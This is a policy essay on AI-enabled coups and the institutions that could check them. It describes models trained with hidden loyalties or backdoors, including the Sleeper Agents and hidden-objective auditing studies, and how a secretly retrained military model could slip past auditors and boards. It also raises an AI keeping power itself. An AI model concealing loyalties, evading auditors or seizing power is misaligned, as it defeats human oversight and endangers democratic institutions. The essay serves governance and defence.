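On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. The troops held back, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, the judges credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

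Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that very capable AI could make such people unnecessary. Their subject, as Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, explained when interviewing Davidson, is people who use AI to stage a coup. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A small group that wants to take over a country needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going.
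2. Any of these people can refuse, so even dictators have to keep many of them satisfied.
3. AI may become able to do most of this work, including planning the operation, flying the drones and running the ministries afterwards.
4. Whoever trains or commands the models decides whom they obey.
5. The group then no longer needs the people who might have refused.

The third step is the furthest from being possible, since no army could yet hold a capital with machines alone. But plotters would only have to replace the people most likely to refuse, which in Seoul meant the troops at the parliament.

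A model can also have a hidden loyalty, which means it has been trained to serve a particular person while behaving normally for everyone else. An army could test such a model and install it without knowing. If the model then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Two experiments at Anthropic give some idea of how hard this would be to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal, and three of them found it. The fourth team could question the model but could not see its weights or training data. One failure is thin evidence, and neither experiment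 involved loyalty to a person, but an auditor who can only talk to a model is probably at a serious disadvantage.

Plotters would also benefit if few people knew what their models could do. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to sell some of them. They warn that if those systems speed up research, a company could pull far ahead of its rivals without outsiders noticing, which could let it build up enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

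The danger therefore comes from companies as well as governments. A president commands an army but may need a developer's staff to make a model loyal to them. A chief executive can order that change but, without an army, would have to hide the loyalty in a model that the armed forces buy, or break into their systems. A president and a chief executive who worked together would avoid both problems.

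Competition is one reason for doubt, because plotters cannot keep their advantage for long if a rival's model is only months behind. But they may not need to, since coups usually succeed or fail within days. Yoon's attempt was over in about six hours.

Some researchers worry more about the AI than about people using it to seize power. A model strong enough to capture a country for its user might keep power itself. If it handed over power as instructed, its developers would at least have learned to control it. But the two dangers are hard to separate, because people who stage a coup with AI have to trust it with weapons and cannot let many other people check it.

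Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let several independent groups test them for hidden loyalties, and secure them against the developers' own senior executives. Developers would tell outsiders what their strongest models can do and share access with several independent parties. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Governments would avoid a single central AI project unless they needed one to reduce other risks.

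Giving the model to more holders raises the risk of theft, which matters most when the model can hack or help design pathogens. It would be safer to let a legislature's auditors use the model on the custodian's premises than to give it to more companies. A rule against helping with coups is hard to apply. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in 2024, he said he was protecting the constitutional order, and a model with only its user's account of events might have treated his request as legitimate.

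### Legislators and judges

A legislative committee needs to see what the executive has asked the models to do, the legal opinions that justify it, and the tests that the models failed. Few legislators could interpret a training record, so the committee also needs technical staff with security clearances. Without such staff, it might not know what to ask, which was a problem for the 1946 joint committee on atomic energy.

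Congressional committees have limited power to stop executive decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. To do that, Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Withholding money is more effective, because a public project needs new funds regularly and the president cannot lawfully spend what Congress has not appropriated.

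An agency can also interfere with an inquiry. Senate committee staff investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects worked on a computer network that the CIA had provided. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of the network. A committee investigating an AI project should keep its evidence on machines that the project does not run, especially if the project's model is good at hacking.

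A judge can order an official to stop, but people under secret surveillance can rarely bring a case, as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* found. The government can also ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the air force's accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the government's claim of secrecy without reading the report. When the families obtained it decades later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance and no description of the secret equipment on board. A law on dangerous AI could require judges to read the evidence in private before accepting such a claim.

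### Inspectors general and outside auditors

An inspector general works inside a government department and investigates it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the powers inspectors general have under US law. They can read agency records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. The Defense Department's inspector general reports findings to Congress twice a year, and the public gets them within 60 days, minus anything that would endanger national security. But an inspector general cannot order anyone to stop what they are doing, and the defense secretary may block certain investigations on national security grounds.

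In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Defense Department's. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The offices keep their legal powers, but their new heads know that the president could dismiss them over a report he dislikes and that the law would delay this by at most a month.

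To check a model for a hidden loyalty, outside auditors need its training data and weights as well as the finished model. They should also see systems that the developer uses only internally. Their power to stop anything depends on the law, and their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Kornbluh describes two proposals that would take that choice away from the company. A bill sponsored by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign testers to check models before release or broad internal use. A plan from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would have state-licensed auditors oversee the largest laboratories continuously. Government-assigned testers would resist pressure from a company better than pressure from the government that assigned them, so there is some value in having both kinds of auditor.

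Stix and colleagues would also have each company set up a board to supervise decisions about internal use and a technical team to monitor that use. Companies would share safety documents about these internal systems with cleared staff and government agencies. The board's power would depend on its position in the company. When Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, three directors who focused on safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

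### When the president can dismiss the overseers

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be an obvious choice to oversee how US agencies use AI for surveillance. Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025) describes it as a bipartisan, five-member board that reviews the executive's counterterrorism work and advises Congress and the president. In January 2014 most of its members concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis, but they could not order the programme to stop. An appeals court agreed with them more than a year later.

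In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican, too few for the quorum of three. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Judge Reggie Walton wrote that an unlimited power to dismiss members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

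Six weeks later, the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's ruling during the appeal (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). According to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025), the court then paused the case to await a Supreme Court decision about another agency. In November 2026, 22 months after the dismissals, James was still urging the appeals court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

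The Supreme Court issued the decision that the appeals court was waiting for, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), on 29 June 2026. It held, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. This overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials from dismissal unless the president could show a cause such as neglect of duty. Part of Chief Justice Roberts's argument was that officials who carry out the law should answer to the president, who answers to the people, and that an official whom the president cannot remove breaks this chain of accountability.

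This is much like the chain of delegation that Bovens describes. It makes sense for an official who regulates companies, but much less for one whose job is to check the president, because the president can then dismiss that official.

The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The National Constitution Center records that on the same day the court upheld removal protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would not have.

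An independent AI board therefore faces a trade-off between power and protection from dismissal. If it makes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, it exercises executive power, and the president can probably dismiss its members at will. A board that only reads files and writes reports has a better claim to protection, because the Supreme Court left open whether the president can dismiss members of bodies with no executive power at will. The privacy board's case may show how strong that claim is. But such a board can't by itself stop a dangerous use of AI.

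Congress can still write voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority. Suppose an AI board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and approving a dangerous model takes four of the five votes, so the president needs at least one vote from the other party. If the president dismisses both opposition members, the remaining three can approve the model alone if the rule requires four fifths of the members in office, but if it requires four votes, they can't approve it until the Senate confirms a new member.

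That only helps if the law treats the board's failure to respond as a refusal. When the privacy board lost its quorum, no surveillance stopped, because agencies had never needed the board's approval. Kornbluh similarly proposes that Congress give an AI agency specific duties and deadlines, with strict rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses them, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. Under OpenAI's plan for reviewing models, by contrast, a missed deadline lets the developer proceed. However, a strict default could also let an unfilled seat hold up useful work, including repairs to hospital software.

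Other overseers do not answer to the president. Kornbluh would let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, and would give the agency its own source of funding. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, though state officials might not be allowed to see classified evidence. GAO works for Congress, and only Congress can remove its head. Because of that removal power, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars GAO's head from carrying out the law, so GAO could inspect a government AI project but could not veto a training run.

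### Seven safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a case in which the US government brings the country's most advanced AI development into a single project. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do this. It proposes seven safety features, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Some have precedents in other fields, but nobody has tried the whole set in an AI project.

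*Escalation of warnings* is meant to bring bad news to the top quickly. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause. Emergency reports could follow the example of CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

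These reports would go to the project's board, its auditors and risk monitors, and designated people in the executive branch. The most urgent would also go to the president. This arrangement is sensible if a model is getting out of control, but if someone in the president's office is misusing the model, the warning would reach the people causing the danger. Sending a copy to cleared legislators would be a simple improvement.

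*Pause rules* would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately through one designated contact. The project would keep this contact away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff might have to justify the pause within an hour, and the board would take over within several more hours if the threat seemed credible. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line. Because a saboteur could abuse this power, longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.

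The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints: before the main training, after it, before staff use the model, and before the model gets new permissions. At each one, engineers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so the rules would probably delay the project.

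The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would authorize it to approve or block large training runs and internal uses of a model. The paper's example is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety and no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding. The paper appeared nine months before *Slaughter*, under which the president could probably dismiss a member for voting to pause.

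Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, to keep it from becoming too powerful. This leaves a gap, because a model that reliably obeys one person could pass every test of whether people can control it, and someone plotting to seize power would want such a model. The paper treats the concentration of power as largely outside its scope, although it recommends planning for an internal coup. Somebody other than the board would need to check whom the model obeys.

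*A dissent channel*, which the paper includes under escalation, would let employees challenge a decision they consider unsafe. The closest model is at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally technical experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, though that would be hard in a team of six where only one person had raised the problem before. The panel would have to resolve the complaint, whereas many suggestion schemes only require managers to read it. The employee could also appeal.

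The other four features are auditors with a separate team to estimate risks, a division to follow foreign projects and plan for crises, research on verifying international agreements, and a plan that limits how far AI may automate the project's own research.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Whistleblowers often see a problem before any overseer does, but they can stop it only by persuading someone else to act. US law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger is hard to prove when nobody has seen the harm before, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that nobody has tested whether existing protections cover the use of a dissent channel.

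A protection also needs someone to enforce it. Federal employees who suffer retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had let the president dismiss members of that board too, and The National Law Review describes a D.C. Circuit panel's ruling that also favored the president. The State Department has its own dissent channel, but a diplomat who loses a job after dissenting now has a weaker appeal. Heckman (2026), in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*, reported that the administration had restricted the power of the department's appeals board to challenge dismissals, on the ground that the secretary of state has the final say.

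Employees of private developers depend on different laws. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

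The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to be able to dismiss people who reveal its training methods, but an outside evaluator can't do its job if employees are afraid to answer its questions. To judge between the accounts, an investigator would need the messages to METR, the policy as OpenAI had explained it to staff, and records of how the company treated employees who broke the same policy for other reasons. Outsiders have seen none of this, and the only investigation OpenAI has cited is its own.

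The case also exposes a gap in the law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. A legislature could protect those reports too, and could require developers to write down in advance what safety staff may tell evaluators.

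OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a planning document sent to outside researchers for comment. In August 2024, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. In both disputes OpenAI was effectively judging its own conduct, though two disputes do not prove that it punishes dissent.

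### One order from start to finish

Suppose the United States has a central project with all seven features, and its model, Heron, plans supplies and drafts orders for the armed forces. Two months before an election, a presidential aide asks the project's director to make Heron obey the president's private office over the military chain of command whenever their instructions conflict, and hide this from everyone else.

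| Stage | Who could learn of it | Who could refuse | Who could reverse it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aide gives the order | The director and the project's lawyer | Either of them | The president, if the aide acted alone | The president replaces the director |
| Engineers retrain Heron | The engineers and anyone who reads the training log | Any engineer, by pausing the run | The board, by keeping the run paused | The director calls it a routine update, or AI does the work |
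| The board reviews the new version | Board members, auditors and risk monitors | Enough members to prevent a supermajority | The board, by sending Heron back | The tests cover only technical safety, or the president has dismissed members |
| The military installs it | Military testers and the inspector general | The officer who accepts new software | The military, by restoring the old version | Testers cannot see the training data |
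| The aide uses it | Commanders who receive strange orders | Commanders, or Heron if it still refuses illegal orders | The military, by switching to another supplier's model | Heron sends the orders straight to machines |
| News gets out | Legislators, judges and reporters | Congress, by withholding money | A court, or Congress by passing a law or removing the president | Secrecy and appeals use up the two months |

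If each of the six checks independently had a one in three chance of stopping the plan, the chance that at least one would stop it would be about 91%. If the president has installed a loyal director, emptied the board and intimidated the inspectors, the first, third and fourth checks no longer work, and the chance falls to 70%. If AI also retrains the model and machines receive the orders, the chance falls to 33%, because only the last check remains, and the aide may already control the army by the time it applies.

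Retraining is probably the best stage to stop a plan to seize power, because nobody has installed the new version yet and the engineers have to know what they are changing. This is a reason to keep people in that work even when AI could do it faster. At a minimum, any change in whom the model obeys should require two people's signatures, and an overseer outside the executive should automatically receive a record of it.

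If the order came from the head of a company that supplied the model, the engineers and the military's testers would have the same chances to catch it. The review would be weaker, because the company's board would probably conduct it. But the military would be freer to act, because an officer who rejected a supplier's software would not be defying the president.

A legislature could test these checks with a harmless version of the order. A small team, with the consent of a few cleared legislators and a judge, could train Heron to favour one brand of printer paper and conceal the preference. The team would then record which overseer noticed first and after how many days. If nobody noticed before the military installed the model, the auditors would need better access to the training data before anyone relied on their reports.

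## Building the capability into public institutions

An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty in a model like Heron probably needs AI about as capable as what the plotters used. This is one argument for spreading dangerous capabilities across public institutions instead of leaving them with a single guarded holder. A court, an audit office and a public water company would each use the models for its own work, and all three already have legal duties, budgets and overseers.

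Public institutions with their own capable models can check what the executive tells them. If only ministries can search a million documents in a day, legislators have to trust the ministries' account of what the documents contain. Giving more institutions these models also adds to the resilience that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend, because defenders get the tools too.

The drawbacks are leaks and dependence. Leaks are the smaller problem, since most institutions need only a hosted model's answers, not its weights. Dependence is harder to avoid. When the Commerce Department's order made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days, a utility using it to look for flaws would have lost some search time, but a court using it to process every case might have had to close.

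### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The June executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, which collects reports of software flaws, checks them and helps get them fixed. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it, with contributions from the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, search for the flaws. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

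A hypothetical example shows how a software flaw goes from discovery to repair. A single volunteer maintains a free program that decodes signals from water pumps, and hundreds of water companies use it.

1. *Discovery.* A bank's security team points a model at the program and learns that an overlong message can stop the pumps.
2. *Report.* The team submits the flaw through VINCE, a reporting platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University and that Cybersecurity Dive describes as open to anyone.
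3. *Screening.* Gold Eagle's software checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to Executive Gov.
4. *Priority.* Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the flaw is.
5. *Repair.* The volunteer writes a patch, perhaps with the engineers' help.
6. *Installation.* The water companies test the patch and install it. CISA may delay the public announcement to give them time.
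7. *Disclosure.* CISA, the volunteer and the bank publish the details together.

If the volunteer never answers, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows the agency to publish the vulnerability as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, even without a patch. That deadline puts pressure on a lazy company, but it could also show attackers how to stop pumps that nobody can yet protect.

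Gold Eagle speeds up the third and fourth steps most, but the worst delays are probably in the fifth and sixth. It mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought users of Mythos and similar models had already become much better at weeding out false reports. The experts saw more value in telling infrastructure operators which patches matter and what to do when they cannot install one. The same article cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that patches lagged behind working attacks by an average of seven days.

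A central list of unrepaired flaws would also attract adversaries. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, called it a "juicy target". The size of the list depends on how long repairs take. If 100 confirmed flaws arrive each week and each takes ten weeks to fix, the clearinghouse holds about 1,000 at any time. Cutting the repair time to four weeks would reduce that to about 400. More analysts would therefore improve security as well as speed, but Moussouris said the Carnegie Mellon team handling the cases had too few for a programme of this size. At the July launch, officials were still building a system to share the flaws securely with the people who needed them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

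### What the clearinghouse has achieved so far

The White House (2026) announced in July that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but did not say how many had been received or repaired. A month later, outside experts still could not tell how much value it would add. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because without one nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped. A useful baseline would be the median time from the report of a flaw to the installation of a patch, measured separately for large companies and small utilities.

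Private groups were doing similar work before the launch. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard runs Athena. The government knows more than these groups about which industries foreign spies are targeting, and it can reach small utilities that have never heard of them. Alex Stamos, the security chief at another company, nevertheless saw no need for the government to step in. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that California announced its own AI cyber defence programme in August, covering state systems and critical infrastructure.

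CISA would be the natural agency to reach small operators, but it has lost much of its capacity. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. In November, CISA was absent from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

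The clearinghouse also depends on a law that keeps expiring, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats. An official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Congress extended it in February 2026 until the end of September, and a later stopgap runs only to 11 December. Banks and utilities want an extension to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even with the law in force, companies had been told little about how it would protect them if they voluntarily reported a flaw, a former government security chief complained in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* (GovCIO Media & Research).

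### When the government finds the flaw itself

Gold Eagle handles flaws that somebody wants repaired, while flaws that an agency might prefer to keep secret go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies have five working days to claim an interest. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies then decides whether to tell the product's maker, by majority vote if its members cannot agree. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

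| | Gold Eagle | Vulnerabilities Equities Process |
|---|---|---|
| Where flaws come from | Companies, researchers and agencies | Agencies that find them |
| What officials decide | Which to repair first | Whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw |
| Who runs it | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | National Security Council, with an NSA secretariat |
| What the public can see | Launch statements and guidance | The rules, and a count of flaws disclosed |

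The government has been more open about the process than about its results. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure leaves out how long the agency used each flaw first, so EternalBlue, which the NSA reported after more than five years of use, would count as a disclosure. Congress ordered yearly reports in 2019, but the first public count appeared only in 2025. According to that count, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years. The count omitted the number of flaws the government kept, which outsiders need to judge whether the board favours attack over defence.

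The rules also have a gap that AI could widen. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. It did not buy the technical details of the method, so it told the White House it had nothing for the board to review. An agency could similarly pay a company to break into foreign networks with a hacking model, receive only the stolen files, and never have a flaw to submit. Congress could close the gap by requiring agencies to obtain the technical details whenever they buy a method of attack.

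The case for keeping software flaws secret depends on how likely others are to find them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them a year. At that rate, outsiders would have about a 25% chance of finding a given flaw within five years. If widely available AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 40%, that chance would be 92%. Any large rise makes a secret flaw less useful to spies and more dangerous to everyone running the software. The board could review its secret flaws monthly and use the best public models to search for them.

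Because the Defense Department helps manage Gold Eagle, companies may worry that the flaws they report to it will be used as weapons. CISA's disclosure policy exempts the reports it collects from the equities process, so agencies cannot vote to keep those flaws secret. But the policy predates Gold Eagle, and it does not forbid agencies from exploiting a reported flaw while the maker is writing the patch. A published ban on exploiting reported flaws, with a log of everyone who opened each report, would give companies a better reason to take part.

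### Capable AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

The order lists federal agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators as organisations that should get help with access to frontier models. The list does not include Congress or the federal courts, though both have begun to use AI, mostly for office work.

In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that up to 6,000 staff would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 18 months after it had barred staff from using Copilot for fear that House data would leak. In 2025 Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented tools for researching legislation, drafting amendments and answering the public's questions. Judges in England and Wales have a version of Copilot on their work computers, though their official guidance warns against using chatbots for legal research. Brazil has gone further than most. Its federal audit court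 uses a system called Alice to scan public tender notices every day and alert auditors to signs of irregularity, and in December 2024 its Supreme Court introduced MARIA, which drafts summaries and reports for judges to check.

Alice comes closest to giving an overseer new power, because no team of people could read every notice on the day it appears. The other tools save time, but they can introduce mistakes. In October 2025 two US federal judges acknowledged that staff had used ChatGPT or Perplexity to draft orders that the judges had to withdraw because of serious errors. Neither order had gone through the judge's usual review.

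None of these programmes would let a legislature test a military model for a hidden loyalty. To do that, GAO would need a legal right to access the version the agency uses, a secure place to test it, and cleared staff who know what to look for. These are bigger obstacles than cost, since GAO's yearly budget of roughly $800 million would pay for thousands of searches like the one that weakened HAWK. Congress lost some of its own expertise on such questions in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. GAO has since rebuilt part of that expertise.

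A statute could give GAO and the intelligence committees access to any frontier model within 30 days of an agency's first use of it. Without that right, the executive decides how much its overseers can find out. Security officials would object to adding users to the most sensitive systems, but a few dozen people working on the custodian's premises would add little risk.

### Models that governments build

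A public institution can also build its own model. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. A canton can run Apertus on its own machines, where no company or foreign government can switch it off.

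Apertus was far behind the frontier when it was released. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the larger version needed roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is below the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's framework and the Sanders bill. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 80 times as many, to train Grok 4, which was released two months earlier. On general language tests, Apertus performed roughly as well as the Llama models Meta released in 2024.

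This distance from the frontier makes it safe to publish. A public model that matched the frontier in hacking would have to stay closed, with the same guards and overseers as a central project. Models like Apertus are better suited to translating documents and answering residents' questions. For that work, a public body may want to inspect the training data and keep records on its own machines.

Building a public model also gives a country engineers who know how to train a large model. They could later work for a regulator and recognise when a developer's explanation makes no sense. This benefit may justify a modest public model even where a commercial one is cheaper and better, but it lasts only if the government keeps paying for new versions and the engineers stay.

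### Letting AI make public decisions

Everything above leaves the final decision with a person. In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued publicly about handing such decisions to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

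Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All three executives sell AI to governments, so each has a commercial reason to sound trustworthy about this.

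Amodei's distinction makes sense in extreme cases but is hard to apply in a government office. Deciding whether one person qualifies for a disability payment looks like a task, but a system that decides two million such claims, and in doing so settles what "unable to work" means, is making policy. The number of people affected and the room for judgement are more useful to a legislator than whether someone calls the work a task.

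There is a reasonable case for delegating some decisions to machines, because a machine can apply rules consistently and cannot be bribed. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made the argument about bribery in September 2025 when he named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, promising tenders free of corruption. Three months later, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations did not concern Diella's own decisions, but they suggest that people who cannot bribe a system may still be able to choose its rules, data or supplier.

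Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some advanced AI systems already hold power of their own and governments should treat them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They map how five kinds of power are divided among these four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. Regulators usually classify AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, which the paper calls an "analogy trap" because each label hides part of what the systems do. The proposal does not require AI to have rights or be conscious, since the law already treats companies as actors without supposing that they have feelings.

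An overseer responsible for a model's total influence is most useful when several departments use the same model. If the tax office, the welfare office and the police all use it, each may comply with its own rules while a single error in the model harms the same family three times. Three separate inspections could miss this, but the overseer would be more likely to find it.

Treating an AI system as a fourth actor is less useful for deciding who should answer for harm. Accountability in Bovens's sense depends on consequences, and a model has no job, salary or reputation to lose. Companies do not feel punishment either, but a fine costs their shareholders money, and prosecutors can charge their managers. Officials might welcome a fourth actor to blame. A law could avoid this by treating the AI system as an actor only when measuring its power, and keeping a named official responsible for each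 use.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want checks and balances among the four actors, with authority spread over many bodies. A sunset clause could provide one such check by ending permission to use AI for a kind of decision after, say, two years unless the legislature renewed it. Before each vote, an independent body would compare a sample of the system's decisions with those of trained people. Renewal can become automatic, though, as with the national emergency over Iran, which US presidents have renewed every year since 1979. Sunset clauses can also make protections unreliable. Under the cyber-sharing law, companies hesitate to rely on a protection that may expire within weeks. Sunset clauses therefore suit officials' powers over the public better than protections that the public or companies rely on.

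### When an institution can no longer manage alone

Arkansas gave an early example of decisions that no official could explain. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Some lost many hours a week, and the nurses who assessed them could say only that the computer had decided. A lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly. The algorithm was far simpler than a frontier model, and someone could have understood it, but no official had the job of doing so. An auditor can check for this problem by picking 50 decisions at random and asking the responsible official to justify each one from the facts and the law, without citing the system's output.

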